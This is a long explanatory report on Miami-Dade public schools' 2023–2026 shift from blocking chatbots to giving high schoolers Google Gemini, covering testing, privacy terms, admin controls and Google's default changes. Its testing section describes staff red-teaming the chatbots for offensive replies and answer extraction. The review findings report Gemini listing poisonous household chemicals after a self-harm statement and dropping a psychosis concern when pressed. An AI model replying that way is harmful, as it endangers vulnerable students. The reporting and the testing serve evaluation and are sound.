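# Miami-Dade public schools' rollout of Google Gemini to high school students

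## The district, the chatbot and the change of policy from 2023 to 2025

In 2025 Miami-Dade County Public Schools (M-DCPS) gave more than 100,000 high school students access to Gemini, Google's chatbot. Two years earlier, the district had blocked chatbots. The change involved a round of product testing, several school board measures, a teacher training program and a spring of trials in high schools. Students had access to Gemini before the district had finished writing rules for its use.

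### The school district

Miami-Dade County Public Schools is the largest school district in Florida and the third largest in the United States. On August 13, 2026, the first day of the current school year, it had 300,509 registered students from kindergarten through 12th grade, according to *Miami-Dade County Schools shrunk by about 19,000 students* (2026), by the Miami public radio station WLRN. That was 18,910 fewer than in the spring, and the district has lost about 31,000 students over two years. The first-day count is provisional, since the state bases district funding on an October survey. WLRN attributed much of the decline to federal immigration policy, and the district also expected more families to use vouchers.

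Miami-Dade County Public Schools (M-DCPS) has more than 340 schools, according to its *2025 Strategic Plan Annual Report* (2025). The number of high schools is less certain. AllK12's *Miami-Dade County*, a directory page built on federal data, lists 137 high schools in the county, but that count combines three districts, so it is at best an upper limit for M-DCPS.

Voters elect a nine-member school board, which sets policy and hires a superintendent to run the schools. Jose Dotres held that job from 2022 and led the district throughout the policy change. He left on September 1, 2026, months before his contract ended, under a plan that La Roche Pietri reported in *New chief of schools for Miami-Dade County starts next month* (2026). His successor is Rafael Villalobos, previously the superintendent of the district's South Region. Local 10 News covered his first day in *Rafael Villalobos begins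 first day as Miami-Dade Schools superintendent* (2026).

### What a chatbot is

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content in response to a request, called a prompt. A chatbot is a generative AI program that a person uses by typing or speaking to it. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. Google makes Gemini, and Microsoft makes Copilot.

The chatbot runs on a language model. Its developers train the model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well which piece of a word comes next. They then train it further to give answers that people find useful. To answer a prompt, the program calculates how likely each possible next piece is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can write an essay, make a quiz on fractions or imitate a president passably well.

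The same procedure causes the errors. Predicting likely text does not involve checking facts, so a wrong date or an invented quotation can fit a sentence as well as a real one. Developers can reduce the errors, for instance by having the program search the web before it answers, but they have not eliminated them. A student who does not already know the subject has little way to tell which sentences are false, because the program writes them as confidently as the true ones.

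Gemini for Education is the version of the chatbot that schools provide through school accounts. It has its own data terms and includes settings that school administrators control. Google promotes it as something close to a private tutor. Valle, who heads Google's education business for Florida schools, wrote in *Miami-Dade County Public Schools uses Gemini for Education* (2025) that it helps students organize complex ideas and gives English-language learners translations and definitions as they work. The post includes no data on whether students in Miami got those benefits.

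### From a block to a rollout

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks school districts were deciding whether to allow it. In Local 10 News' *South Florida school districts respond to ChatGPT bans*, dated January 11, 2023, an M-DCPS spokeswoman said the district was looking into the issue and had not made a decision.

Later that year the district blocked ChatGPT and similar tools. The fullest account is *How Miami schools are leading 100,000 students into the AI future*, a New York Times article from May 2025 that WLRN republished. It reported that districts like Miami's feared mass cheating and misinformation. Neighboring Broward County also blocked ChatGPT on all district-owned devices while it studied the consequences, as Hush reported in *Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom* for the television station NBC6. *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*, a January 2023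 survey of large districts by the education news site Chalkbeat, reported that New York City and Baltimore County had blocked the site, while Chicago and Philadelphia had left it open.

Within M-DCPS, the case for reversing the block began with Daniel Mateo, the assistant superintendent of innovation. The Times reported that Mateo first thought of uses for adults: chatbots might summarize reports for principals and suggest lesson ideas to teachers. He then reasoned that if the district trained its staff, teachers could show students how to use a chatbot for learning instead of cheating. Technology staff spent months testing nearly a dozen products before the district chose Gemini for students.

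Meanwhile, on March 13, 2024, the school board approved an item by its vice chair, Monica Colucci. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Miami-Dade County School Board, 2024) required the superintendent to review federal guidelines, state law and the board's own policies on AI, and to start changing the policies if necessary. Colucci also asked how much AI the district was already using, how staff chose the products, and what data they had on AI's effect on learning. The answers were due that June, about a year before the chatbot reached most high school students.

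A second item, from board member Roberto Alonso, followed on September 11, 2024. The Miami-Dade County School Board's *Ethical and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for High School Students* (2024) is mostly about teaching students what AI is. Alonso proposed that the district look into training for teachers and an "AI Hour of Code" in December, which would give every secondary student at least an hour's exposure to AI and its ethics. The item also called for a district framework on generative AI, but the uses it listed were support for educators, communication with parents, and safety, and it did not propose a chatbot account for every high school student.

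Teacher training on some AI programs began that fall, officials told the news outlet Axios the following summer. Some staff may have started earlier, since the district's annual report describes its AI Institute, a training program, as continuing in the 2024–25 school year.

By February 2025, the Miami-Dade County School Board was concerned with which chatbots students used and for what. While the district prepared to give high school students access to Google Gemini, board member Mary Blanco brought forward the board's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companion Apps* (2025), on programs that simulate a friend or partner. Blanco cited a Florida teenager who died by suicide after growing very close to an AI companion, and proposed lessons for students, programs for parents and possible limits on such apps on district devices.

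High schools tried Gemini with students in the spring of 2025. Southwest Miami Senior High, a school of about 2,500 students, was one of the first. By August, students in grades nine through 12 could use the chatbot, with what officials called safeguards, and the district had piloted a few programs in other grades, according to Axios' *AI "is here." Miami-Dade Public Schools wants to create guidelines*, published that month. The youngest students had no access to open AI programs. On August 13, 2025, Google announced that the district was offering Gemini for Education to every high school student and teacher.

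The district's rules lagged behind the rollout. At a board workshop that August, officials acknowledged that they had no formal framework to give staff or students, and the board voted on August 12 to have one written. "This is new territory nationwide," the chief academic officer, Lourdes Diaz, told board members. That is a fair point, but the board had been asking for a review of its policies since March 2024.

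### Why the policy changed

Mateo believed the district could manage the risks that had caused concern in 2023, though nobody at M-DCPS argued that those fears had been mistaken. "AI is just another tool in the arsenal of education," he told the Times. Like any other tool, he said, it had to be used ethically, with guardrails (settings and filters that limit what the chatbot will say or do), and vetted by the district. He hoped students would get quick help when no teacher was around, for example with a calculus problem late at night.

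Alonso told the Times that "every student should have some level of introduction to AI" because it would affect the tools people use in their jobs. At the August 2025 meeting, he repeated a warning from Florida's secretary of commerce, Alex Kelly, that workers who know how to use AI will take jobs from those who don't, as WLRN reported in *AI in schools* (2025). Alonso also argued that a ban could not work. "There's no way of banning this or stopping this," he told Axios.

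Jorge Bulnes, the principal of Southwest Miami Senior High, told the Times that many teenagers were already using chatbots outside school and that "we have an obligation to help them navigate that usage."

Bulnes's argument is the hardest of these to dismiss. A district can block a website on its own network and laptops but not on a student's phone, so a block does little to stop students using chatbots for homework and leaves teachers with no shared tool to teach with. But the argument supports teaching students about chatbots, which a school can do without giving every student an account. The jobs argument depends on a forecast of which skills will last. The Times pointed to an awkward precedent in the earlier campaign to put computer science in schools, whose funders were shifting their attention to AI literacy by 2025.

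In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth," meant to spur schools to bring the fundamentals of AI into all subjects from kindergarten through 12th grade. By then Miami-Dade had already chosen Gemini, trained teachers and begun its trials, so the order cannot explain why the district changed course, but it did give the board federal backing. Alonso cited the order in the August item, the Miami-Dade County School Board's *Developing Districtwide Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Schools* (2025), for its promotion of AI literacy standards, educator training and responsible use. He also cited the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and guidance from the US Department of Education on spending federal money on AI in schools.

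### How many students and teachers

Published counts of the district's high school students differ slightly. The Times reported more than 105,000 in May 2025. Google used 100,000 in an August headline that could be read as including teachers, and again in October, when *Partnering to power Miami’s AI-ready future* (Gomes, 2025) referred to the district's "100,000 high school students." Rounding probably explains most of the gap. Falling enrollment may explain some of it, since the district lost more than 12,000 students across all grades in the 2025–26 school year. If high school enrollment fell at the same rate as overall enrollment, the number in the fall of 2026 is closer to 95,000. Neither the Times nor Google specified whether its count includes charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run.

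The Times reported that the district designed its workshops for 17,000 teachers, and Gomes, a Google executive, said Google was providing an online course to 18,000. Neither figure is the number of teachers trained. The district says it had trained just over 1,000 staff in AI by the end of the 2024–25 school year. Even if all of them were teachers, that is about one in 17 of the district's teachers.

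The student figures also count everyone with access to Gemini, whether or not they use it. Students still had access in February 2026, when Miami-Dade County Public Schools announced in a press release that all its high school students could take full-length practice exams for the SAT, the college admission test, in Gemini with their district login.

### Miami-Dade beside other programs

In May 2025 the Times called the rollout the largest by a US school district to date. By August WLRN was calling it "one of the largest." The Times's ranking may be out of date, because New York City and Los Angeles both have more students than Miami-Dade, and a smaller district could pass 105,000 by opening a chatbot to younger grades.

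When the Times returned to the subject in January 2026, it no longer ranked Miami-Dade first. *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns* (Singer, 2026) treated the district as one case in an international rush to adopt A.I. tools in schools. Some of the other projects were far larger, and many had only just been announced.

| Place | Product | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Miami-Dade County | Google's Gemini | More than 100,000 high school students |
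| Broward County | Microsoft's Copilot | Thousands of teachers and staff |
| El Salvador | A tutoring system using xAI's Grok | More than a million students (announced December 2025) |
| Kazakhstan | OpenAI's ChatGPT Edu | 165,000 educators (announced November 2025) |
| United Arab Emirates | Microsoft AI tools and training | More than 200,000 students and educators (announced November 2025) |
| Estonia | ChatGPT and Gemini | Teachers first, then students in some high schools |
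| Iceland | Gemini or Anthropic's Claude | Several hundred teachers, no students for now |

Broward County's school district is the closest comparison. Like Miami-Dade, it blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and it later introduced a chatbot for employees. Iceland limited its rollout to teachers, partly out of concern that students who rely on a chatbot would miss some of what school is meant to give them. Researchers at the University of Iceland are to study how the teachers used it. Estonia gave chatbots to students, but it pressed the companies to adapt them first. Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI on a version for schools that responds to students' questions with further questions.

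Singer also recalled One Laptop per Child, an earlier global effort to give schoolchildren computers. Researchers who studied hundreds of schools in Peru found that the program improved neither students' cognitive skills nor their academic results.

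## How the district tested and chose a chatbot

The district's technology staff spent months comparing nearly a dozen AI tools before any high school tried Gemini with students. They already had some products in mind. Miami-Dade County Public Schools' *State of Technology* (2023), a slide presentation from May of the year the district blocked ChatGPT, lists Google Bard (later renamed Gemini) and Microsoft Copilot under the heading "Tools of the Future."

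### The tests

Staff assessed the tools for accuracy, privacy and fairness, according to the New York Times article that WLRN republished. The top contenders were Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The Times did not name the other tools.

To check accuracy, a tester can ask questions with known answers and count the errors. To check fairness, a tester might submit the same essay under different students' names and compare the feedback. Checking privacy mostly means reading the supplier's terms, since nobody can tell from a chatbot's replies what the company does with the text afterwards. The Times did not report how Miami-Dade's staff measured any of these criteria or how much weight they gave each one, and the district has published no scores.

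Staff also deliberately tried to make the chatbots fail, which software companies call red-teaming. Members of Mateo's team posed as teenage hackers and typed rude comments to see whether the chatbots would produce racist, violent or sexually explicit replies. "We were tasked with trying to break AI," Jeannette Tejeda, an instructional technology specialist, told the Times. Natasha Singer, the Times reporter who visited the district, said in PBS's *Schools Race to Keep Pace with AI in the Classroom* (2026), an interview from August of that year, that the testers also tried to get the chatbots to give away answers. This was directly relevant to cheating, one of the fears behind the 2023 block.

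The district chose Gemini for its students partly because Google offered content and privacy protections for teenagers. For example, Mateo said Google does not train its AI models on what students type. The district may also have had other reasons, such as price. The Times did not report what protections OpenAI and Microsoft offered, so it is hard to know how close the choice was.

Mateo then demonstrated the student version to nearly 400 principals by live video. "Principals need to be aware this is what students have access to," he said. The demonstration showed the product to the people who would have to answer parents' complaints, but it used only a handful of prompts and was not further testing.

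### What the tests could and could not show

Red-teaming is good at finding faults, because one racist reply proves that a product can produce racist replies. It is also a reasonable way to compare products, as long as the testers send the same requests to each.

It is much weaker as evidence of safety. Suppose a team sends a chatbot 1,000 typical student requests and gets no bad replies. If the true rate of bad replies is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 tries is (1 − *p*)^1,000, which falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 0.3%. So a perfect result is compatible with three bad replies per 1,000 requests, which could mean 300 a day if 100,000 students each send one request daily.

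These numbers are only an illustration, since the district has not published how many requests its staff tried. Even the real results would not give a rate for typical use, because hostile requests are not typical. Testers who imagine the worst thing a teenager might type may overlook a student having a long, unhappy conversation with the chatbot late at night.

Gemini has also changed since the district tested it. District employees were using Gemini 2.0 in March 2025, according to Miami-Dade County Public Schools' *2025 EdTECH Progress Report* (2025), so staff probably tested that version or an older one. Google has released newer models since. Meltzer (2026) reported in *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes* that in November 2026 the company said it would make Guided Learning, a mode meant to lead students through a problem in steps, the default on school computers.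 That may well be an improvement, but district staff tried to extract answers from Gemini before Google announced it.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, has also assessed the school version. Its *Gemini K-12* finds important privacy protections but the same safety problems as in the consumer version. The reviewers are most concerned about replies unsuited to a student's age and about limited support on mental health. They advise schools that enable Gemini to have clear policies on its use, especially for conversations about mental health.

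This supports Mateo's point about privacy but casts doubt on the one about content. Both assessments could be right, because Gemini may have been the best product the district tried and still be a poor source of help for a distressed student. Parents cannot check this without the district's scores.

Another district, or Miami-Dade itself a year later, could repeat the test if staff recorded:

- the exact wording of every request, including the follow-up messages in longer conversations
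- the product, the model version and the date
- the type of account, the age attached to it and the settings in force
- the number of times they sent each request, since a chatbot can answer the same one differently
- the full replies
- the rule for scoring a reply, which they should write before they start, and how often two people scoring separately agreed

Staff could then send the same requests after each major update to see whether the chatbot had got worse. They would have good reason to keep some of the requests private, since students could use them to get around the filters, but this would not justify withholding the scores.

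### The contract and the price

No price, contract or school board vote to buy Gemini for Miami-Dade has come to light, though the board's agendas may contain them. The Miami-Dade County School Board's August 2025 item ordering guidance on AI mentions neither Gemini nor a purchase. Any written reply to the board's March 2024 question about how staff chose AI products might include the test results.

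For comparison, Miami-Dade County Public Schools' *Award Invitation to Bid No. ITB-24-021-MF* (2025) is a request for the board to authorize up to $15 million for Microsoft licenses over three years from July 2025. That is $5 million a year, or about $11.85 for each student and employee. Six vendors responded, one of them to decline, and staff recommended a primary supplier and an alternate. According to the same document, the district spent $3.7 million on Microsoft licenses in 2023–24.

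No similar item for Gemini has surfaced, possibly because a district that already has Workspace for Education, Google's package of school software, may pay nothing extra for the chatbot. By October 2025 Google had made Gemini a core service in every edition of the package, according to LHRIC's *Google Workspace for K-12*, a page from a regional technology service for schools. It is unclear which edition Miami-Dade has. By March 2025 the district's principals and senior staff also had Gemini Advanced, a more capable version, but its technology report gives no price for that.

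A free chatbot still takes staff time, including the months of testing. The political drawback is that a chatbot included with software the district already has might reach 100,000 students without a board vote. A $15 million contract has to go before the board at a public meeting, where parents can object.

### The wider partnership with Google

In October 2025 Google announced a broader set of projects with the district and Miami Dade College, a public college in the county. Gomes described two pilots for the schools. One was a tutoring program that would provide personalized lessons throughout a student's education and act as a "digital 'wallet'" for the student's knowledge. District and college leaders had told Google they wanted what students mastered in school to follow them to college and then to work. The other was a tool to help district and school administrators interpret data for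 management decisions. Gomes gave no dates, prices or numbers of schools for either pilot.

The announcement also included teacher training and new online music courses for grades six to 12, both from Google. The district agreed to give people who earn a Google Cloud Certificate a direct route to an interview for a district job. Miami Dade College got a $2 million grant for a national consortium that helps community colleges teach AI.

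It is unclear what became of the two pilots. Google's *How teachers and students in Miami are using AI in the classroom*, a follow-up about a visit in late October, describes lessons at Southwest Miami Senior High but mentions neither pilot. In February 2026 Miami-Dade County Public Schools (2026) presented its free SAT practice exams as part of a "continued landmark collaboration" with Google and did not mention the pilots either. This is weak evidence that they failed, since a small trial can run for a long time without publicity. The wallet would presumably need a record of each student's strengths and weaknesses over many years, so parents have good reason to ask whether such a record exists, who holds it and whether a family can have it deleted.

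### Los Angeles and its chatbot, Ed

Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the country, hired a start-up to build it a chatbot called Ed. Ed was supposed to direct students to the right resources and let parents check that their children were on track. The district launched it with "huge fanfare," Singer told PBS, but the start-up soon turned out not to be equipped to build a chatbot for so big a district. People raised questions about how it handled students' personal information. The Justice Department then brought charges of defrauding the start-up's investors.

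Singer described the two cases as a "tale of two school districts going opposite directions." Singer said Miami-Dade had a sophisticated technology department that tested the commercial products in "a very methodical, careful way." By the same account, Los Angeles could have used Gemini or a Microsoft product but picked a small company without a track record, and Singer did not know why.

Much of the difference may be due to Miami-Dade buying a finished product instead of commissioning a new one. Its staff could try to make Gemini fail before giving it to students, which is impossible with a chatbot that has not been built. Google is also unlikely to collapse during a school year. But Singer was comparing how two districts chose a supplier, and Ed's failure is not evidence that Gemini helps students in Miami. In the same interview, Singer said parents were asking schools to test AI before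 giving it to every student. Miami-Dade did test Gemini for accuracy, privacy, fairness and offensive replies, but the criteria that the Times reported did not include whether students learned more with it.

### Depending on Google

In Miami-Dade, convenience was at least as strong an argument for Microsoft as for Google. When a school already uses a supplier's software, students have logins, technicians know the settings, and teachers have one less system to learn. In a planning document that seems to date from January 2023, Miami-Dade County Public Schools said it was keeping Microsoft Teams because teachers had used it since the pandemic closures. The district was moving its courses to Schoology, a learning platform that belongs to neither company. The district's undated guide *Accessing Applications via Office 365 for Students* directs students to Microsoft's Office 365 for their email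 and other applications.

The district also had ties to Google. By March 2025 every employee could use Gemini with a district login, and the district wanted each new laptop to come with a license for managing Google's Chrome operating system. Still, convenience alone does not explain why the district chose Gemini over Copilot, which makes it somewhat more believable that the tests and the terms for teenagers mattered. Neighboring Broward County chose Microsoft 365 Copilot for its staff. Caribbean National Weekly's *BCPS teams up with Microsoft for groundbreaking districtwide AI rollout* called the rollout the world's largest school deployment of that product.

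The risk is that the supplier changes its terms once schools rely on it. In November 2026 Google announced that schools could use its search engine with AI features or not at all. *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) described the plan as an on/off switch for AI. Los Angeles, which had restricted students' use of AI that September, had reportedly been using another company's app to block the AI summaries in Google's search results. *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reported that the district was reviewing the announcement. Kelly Gonez, a member of its school board, called the move a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage," according to *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026).

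The condition has little effect on Miami-Dade as long as the district wants AI in its schools. If the board changed its mind, turning off AI would also mean giving up Google's search engine. The condition could also matter for the youngest students, who had no access to open AI programs in August 2025, according to Axios. Google used to limit Gemini in schools to users aged 13 and over but has now opened it to all ages. Education Week's *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026) called the result "a race to adapt."

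Districts can still decide against Gemini. Chicago dropped its plan to bring the chatbot to high schoolers in the 2026–27 school year but kept an AI-assisted literacy tool for younger children, according to Eng (2026), in *CPS scraps Google Gemini plan for high schoolers this year*. Unlike Chicago, which only had to cancel a plan, Miami-Dade would have to withdraw a chatbot that teachers already use in lessons and students can use to practice for the SAT.

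## What students can and cannot do with a school Gemini account

Students in Miami-Dade use much the same chatbot as the public, but their school accounts have different data terms and some stricter filters. The district's settings and Google's terms for schools apply when a student signs in with a district login, but not when the same student uses Gemini with a personal account.

### Signing in

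A district sorts its accounts into groups, such as one for ninth graders and one for teachers. Administrators can turn Gemini on or off for everyone or for particular groups, according to Google's help page for them, *Turn the Gemini App on or off*. A district can therefore give Gemini to its high schools and withhold it from its elementary schools.

The group also has one of two age labels, one for groups in which some or all users are under 18 and one for groups in which everybody is an adult. Google says on a separate help page that it treats every account at a primary or secondary school as under 18 until an administrator marks it otherwise. The label does not change automatically, so a senior who turns 18 in October keeps the under-18 version unless somebody changes the setting.

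Gemini has stricter content rules for users under 18, according to Google's *Quickstart Guide to Gemini for Education and Gemini Notebook for Admins* (2026). New users see an introduction to using AI responsibly. The first time they ask a factual question, Gemini automatically checks its reply against Google Search. This is a sensible lesson because Gemini's replies sometimes contain made-up facts, but students presumably have to start later checks themselves.

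The label also restricts other Google services. Students under 18 cannot post comments on YouTube or use Gemini in Chrome, a version of the chatbot built into the web browser. SafeSearch, a filter for explicit search results, is on by default.

Administrators have much less control over what students discuss with the chatbot. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a review of the school version from January, found that schools could not block particular subjects, such as mental health. Students with the same label get the same filters, whether they are 14 or 17.

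### Who can read the conversations

Google saves a student's conversations for 18 months by default. The district can shorten this to three months, extend it to 36, or turn the history off. Students cannot change this setting. With the history off, they lose access to a conversation as soon as they leave it, though Google may still store it for up to 72 hours to run the service.

A student who deletes a Gemini conversation can no longer see it, but an administrator may still be able to read it. Administrators can search students' prompts and Gemini's replies in Vault, Google's archive tool. Google (2026) announced on June 11 that administrators could also use Vault to keep Gemini conversations for as long as they choose, even if the user deletes them. Administrators can also switch off deletion and temporary chats, according to Android Authority's *Google just made it harder to ditch the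 Gemini paper trail*.

Google's *Use Vault to search Gemini app* explains that an administrator can search the Gemini conversations of up to 5,000 accounts at once, or of a whole group. Each result shows the student's email address, the time, the prompt and the reply. An exported file also includes the rest of the same conversation from the 12 hours before and after.

Teachers cannot do any of this unless the district makes them administrators. Common Sense Media also found that schools had few ways to get an alert when a conversation became worrying. A district can therefore use Vault to see what a student in trouble wrote, but only once somebody has a reason to look. Automatic alerts would help staff know when to look, although students who knew about them might take their worries to a chatbot the school cannot see.

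Google (2025) told schools in May 2025 that administrators could also view reports on overall use of Gemini. Miami-Dade could therefore find out how much its students use the chatbot, but no such figures appear to be public.

It is also unclear which of the following settings Miami-Dade has chosen. State record-keeping duties may limit its choice.

| Setting | What administrators can choose |
|---|---|
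| Access to Gemini | On or off, for everyone or for particular groups |
| Age label | Under 18 (the default in schools) or 18 and older |
| Saved conversations | 3, 18 (the default) or 36 months, or no history |
| Deletion and temporary chats | Allow or block |
| Retention in Vault | A fixed period or indefinitely |
| Subjects students may discuss | No setting, as of January 2026 |
| Compulsory Guided Learning | No setting, as of January 2026 |

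### What Google promises about students' data

Gemini is one of the "core services" under Google's terms for schools. Google promises that nobody will review students' conversations or use them to train generative AI models outside the district without permission. Google's *Guide to AI in Education* says that the core services carry no ads and that Google never uses data from school accounts to personalize ads. Google's general terms, by contrast, allow human reviewers to read conversations with Gemini and allow Google to use them to improve its products.

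The school terms do not cover everything a student does with a district login. Google Search is an "additional service," and Google says its general terms and privacy policy govern most additional services. Schools must provide or obtain consent before minors use them. A student who asks Gemini a question and then types the same question into Google Search may therefore come under two sets of terms.

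Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* describes new settings, starting in November, for search history and personalized recommendations. In *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, Torney, who heads AI assessments at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, objected that Google was turning these settings on for under-18 school accounts unless somebody opted out.

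Outsiders can check some of Google's promises more easily than others. Anyone with a student account can test the filters, and a district can delete a conversation in a test account and see whether it still appears in Vault. But no parent or school official can search Google's training data for a Miami student's essay. Google lists certifications under several international standards, including ISO 27001 for information security. These involve outside auditors, who provide some assurance by examining a company's controls and procedures but do not trace individual students' conversations.

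Common Sense Media rated the school version's use of data as low risk, the best of its eight ratings. Its reviewers could assess Google's terms and the tools for administrators, but they could not see what went into Google's models. Google's promise not to train on students' entries is still useful because a district could sue if Google broke it, but someone would first have to discover the breach, probably through a leak or another lawsuit.

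### FERPA and COPPA

Google says the school version supports compliance with two federal privacy laws. Using it does not by itself make a district compliant, because schools have their own duties.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 applies to schools that receive federal education money. It gives parents the right to see their child's education records, to ask for corrections and, with exceptions, to decide whether the school may disclose them. These rights pass to the student at 18. One exception lets a school share records, without a parent's signature, with a company that does work school staff would otherwise do. The school must keep direct control over how the company uses and maintains the records, and the company may use them only for that work. Schools commonly rely on this exception for software.

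FERPA defines education records as records that relate directly to a student and are maintained by the school or someone acting for it. A conversation saved for 18 months under a student's name seems to fit that definition. If so, a parent could ask to read it, and the district would have up to 45 days to comply.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 regulates companies that knowingly collect personal information online from children under 13, or whose services are aimed at them. They must tell parents what they collect, get verifiable parental consent before collecting it, let parents review and delete the data, and keep it no longer than necessary. Under guidance from the Federal Trade Commission, a school can consent in place of parents if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes.

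COPPA has little effect on Miami-Dade's rollout because almost all high school students are at least 13. It would matter if the district gave Gemini to younger grades. Neither law sets standards for what a chatbot tells a student, so a chatbot that complies with both can still give dangerous advice.

### The filters in practice

In a demonstration of Gemini for nearly 400 principals, Mateo wanted to show the guardrails that come on when a student logs in with a school account. When he typed "Write an essay for me on Romeo and Juliet," Gemini offered to help structure the essay instead. When he asked how to make a bomb, a warning appeared in red letters that the information was inappropriate, according to WLRN's republished article.

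Those were easy cases. A student who wants an essay can ask for one paragraph at a time, and dangerous conversations rarely start with a request as direct as the one about the bomb.

Common Sense Media's reviewers rated the overall risk of the school version of Gemini as high. They tested it on 13 mental health topics, in short and long conversations, and with requests about homework, sex and drugs. When a tester using an under-18 account made a statement about self-harm, Gemini responded appropriately, but its next reply included a list of poisonous household chemicals. In another conversation, it identified symptoms of psychosis but dropped the subject when the tester insisted that nothing was wrong. It also wrote complete essays and filled in uploaded worksheets, even in Guided Learning mode.

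The reviewers also found that Gemini was generally accurate on standard math and science. It consistently told students it was a computer, refused romantic role-play and ended conversations it classed as unsafe. These behaviors should partly reassure Mary Blanco, the board member who raised the dangers of AI companions in February 2025.

The assessment gives examples of failures but no failure rate, so parents cannot learn from it how often a student will get a bad reply. Some of its criticisms apply mainly to younger children, such as the objection that kindergartners and high school juniors get the same replies, written on average at an 11th-grade level. That reading level is less of a problem in a high school, though it could be hard for a ninth grader or a student still learning English.

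Even so, the examples show that the filters can fail. Mateo and the reviewers got different results on essays, perhaps because they worded their requests differently. Google may also have changed Gemini between the spring of 2025 and January 2026. It has changed Gemini again since January, and Torney was citing the January tests when he repeated the "high risk" rating that August.

In July 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) gave a worse rating, "unacceptable," to the AI features in Google Search, which answer a query directly rather than just listing websites. The features completed all 180 homework assignments that testers gave them, according to Torney, and failed in all five categories of severe harm, including by missing signs of suicide risk. Google replied that the report "tests a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries," as quoted in PBS News' *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable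 risk to children, new report finds*. That objection may be fair for some of the harm tests, but it is weak for the homework result because students do paste homework questions into search engines.

### Guided Learning, notebooks and SAT practice

A student who asks Guided Learning to solve an equation should get a question about the first step instead. Kevin McKee, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Meltzer that developers normally train AI models to do the user's work, but "students need to do the work themselves in order to learn."

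Common Sense Media called the mode promising, but its main complaint was that students could switch back to ordinary Gemini at any time, so it worked only for those who already wanted to learn that way. Teachers have a similar difficulty with Gems, which are versions of Gemini with instructions they write themselves. A teacher can share a Gem that gives hints on a chemistry assignment, but students can still open the ordinary chatbot and ask for the answers.

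NotebookLM, which Google now calls Gemini Notebook, works from documents the user supplies, such as class notes or a textbook chapter. It turns them into quizzes, flashcards, or audio and video summaries. Relying on these documents should reduce invented facts but will not eliminate them. Administrators switch NotebookLM on separately from Gemini, and it is unclear whether Miami-Dade's students have it.

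Miami-Dade County Public Schools announced the SAT practice exams on February 13, 2026. The exams use material from The Princeton Review, a test preparation company, and Gemini gives students personalized feedback. The district said it had emailed instructions to all high school students and parents, and it presented the exams as a way to narrow the "opportunity gap" between families who can pay for tutoring and those who can't.

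The College Board, which runs the SAT, already offered free full-length practice tests online, so the feedback may be a more useful addition than the free practice, if it is accurate. The district's announcement included no evidence that students who practiced with Gemini scored higher.

### Gemini for all ages in August 2026

In August 2026 Google added a Gemini tab for students of all ages to Google Classroom, its platform for assignments and course materials. The tab had previously been on by default only for students 18 and older. Students can use it to make flashcards, quizzes and study guides from their teachers' materials, get help with assignments and generate images. The change made Gemini the only chatbot open to schoolchildren of every age, according to *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026). Microsoft's Copilot is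 off by default for students, and schools can turn it on only for those 13 and older.

The main objection was that Gemini was on by default. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, told Jiang that schools normally have time to weigh a new feature before adopting it, but now had to cope with new technology "whenever the tech industry decides we have to deal with it." Several administrators learned of the change only afterwards, according to Torney. Google replied that it had announced the plan in June and that districts could turn Gemini off at any time.

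The change did not by itself open Gemini to Miami-Dade's younger students. Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom* explains that the tab stays hidden from students unless the district has also turned on the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook for them. The effect may have been small even in the high schools, because the district had been moving its courses to Schoology, a competing platform.

### The November 2026 plan

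On November 3, 2026, Google announced that it would reverse the default, so that Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Google Search will be off for schools until an administrator turns them on. In *Designing responsible AI for learning*, Phillips (2026) presented the change as an update to schools' controls. Schools that refuse the AI tools will also lose Google Search.

*Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the new default takes effect in 2027. Students at a school that has banned AI will then see a message that Search is unavailable. Google was already adding Guided Learning to Classroom worldwide and testing it in Search at some US schools, according to *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026). Guided Learning will become the standard chatbot mode in Classroom, which should make it harder to get a finished answer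 by accident. A student who wants one may still be able to switch modes.

Phillips, who runs Google's education business, wrote in explanation, "We believe schools should have control over AI in their classrooms," as quoted in NewsRadio WIOD's *Google Disables AI By Default In Schools* (2026). The plan addresses one of Common Sense Media's complaints from July, that schools could not turn off the AI answers in Search, by letting them turn off Search altogether. Separate switches for Search and its AI features would give schools more control.

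Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, a national union, said Google was "throwing the baby out with the bathwater." Los Angeles school board member Kelly Gonez called the timing "not coincidental," Merod reported. Two months earlier, New York City had blocked AI for roughly 600,000 students through eighth grade and restricted it in high schools. Hours later, Los Angeles had imposed a moratorium on students' use of AI on school devices for the 2026–27 school year, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Gonez's suspicion is understandable, but the timing does not prove that Google was retaliating.

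*As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) reported that by November 27 some districts were considering dropping Google's products entirely unless the company gave them a permanent way to avoid the AI features. No change to the plan had become public by early December.

Miami-Dade has not announced a decision either. For now, the district can keep Gemini by doing nothing. It is unclear whether its existing settings will carry over in 2027 or an administrator will have to turn AI on again to keep both Gemini and Search.

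## Training teachers, and what they and their students did with Gemini

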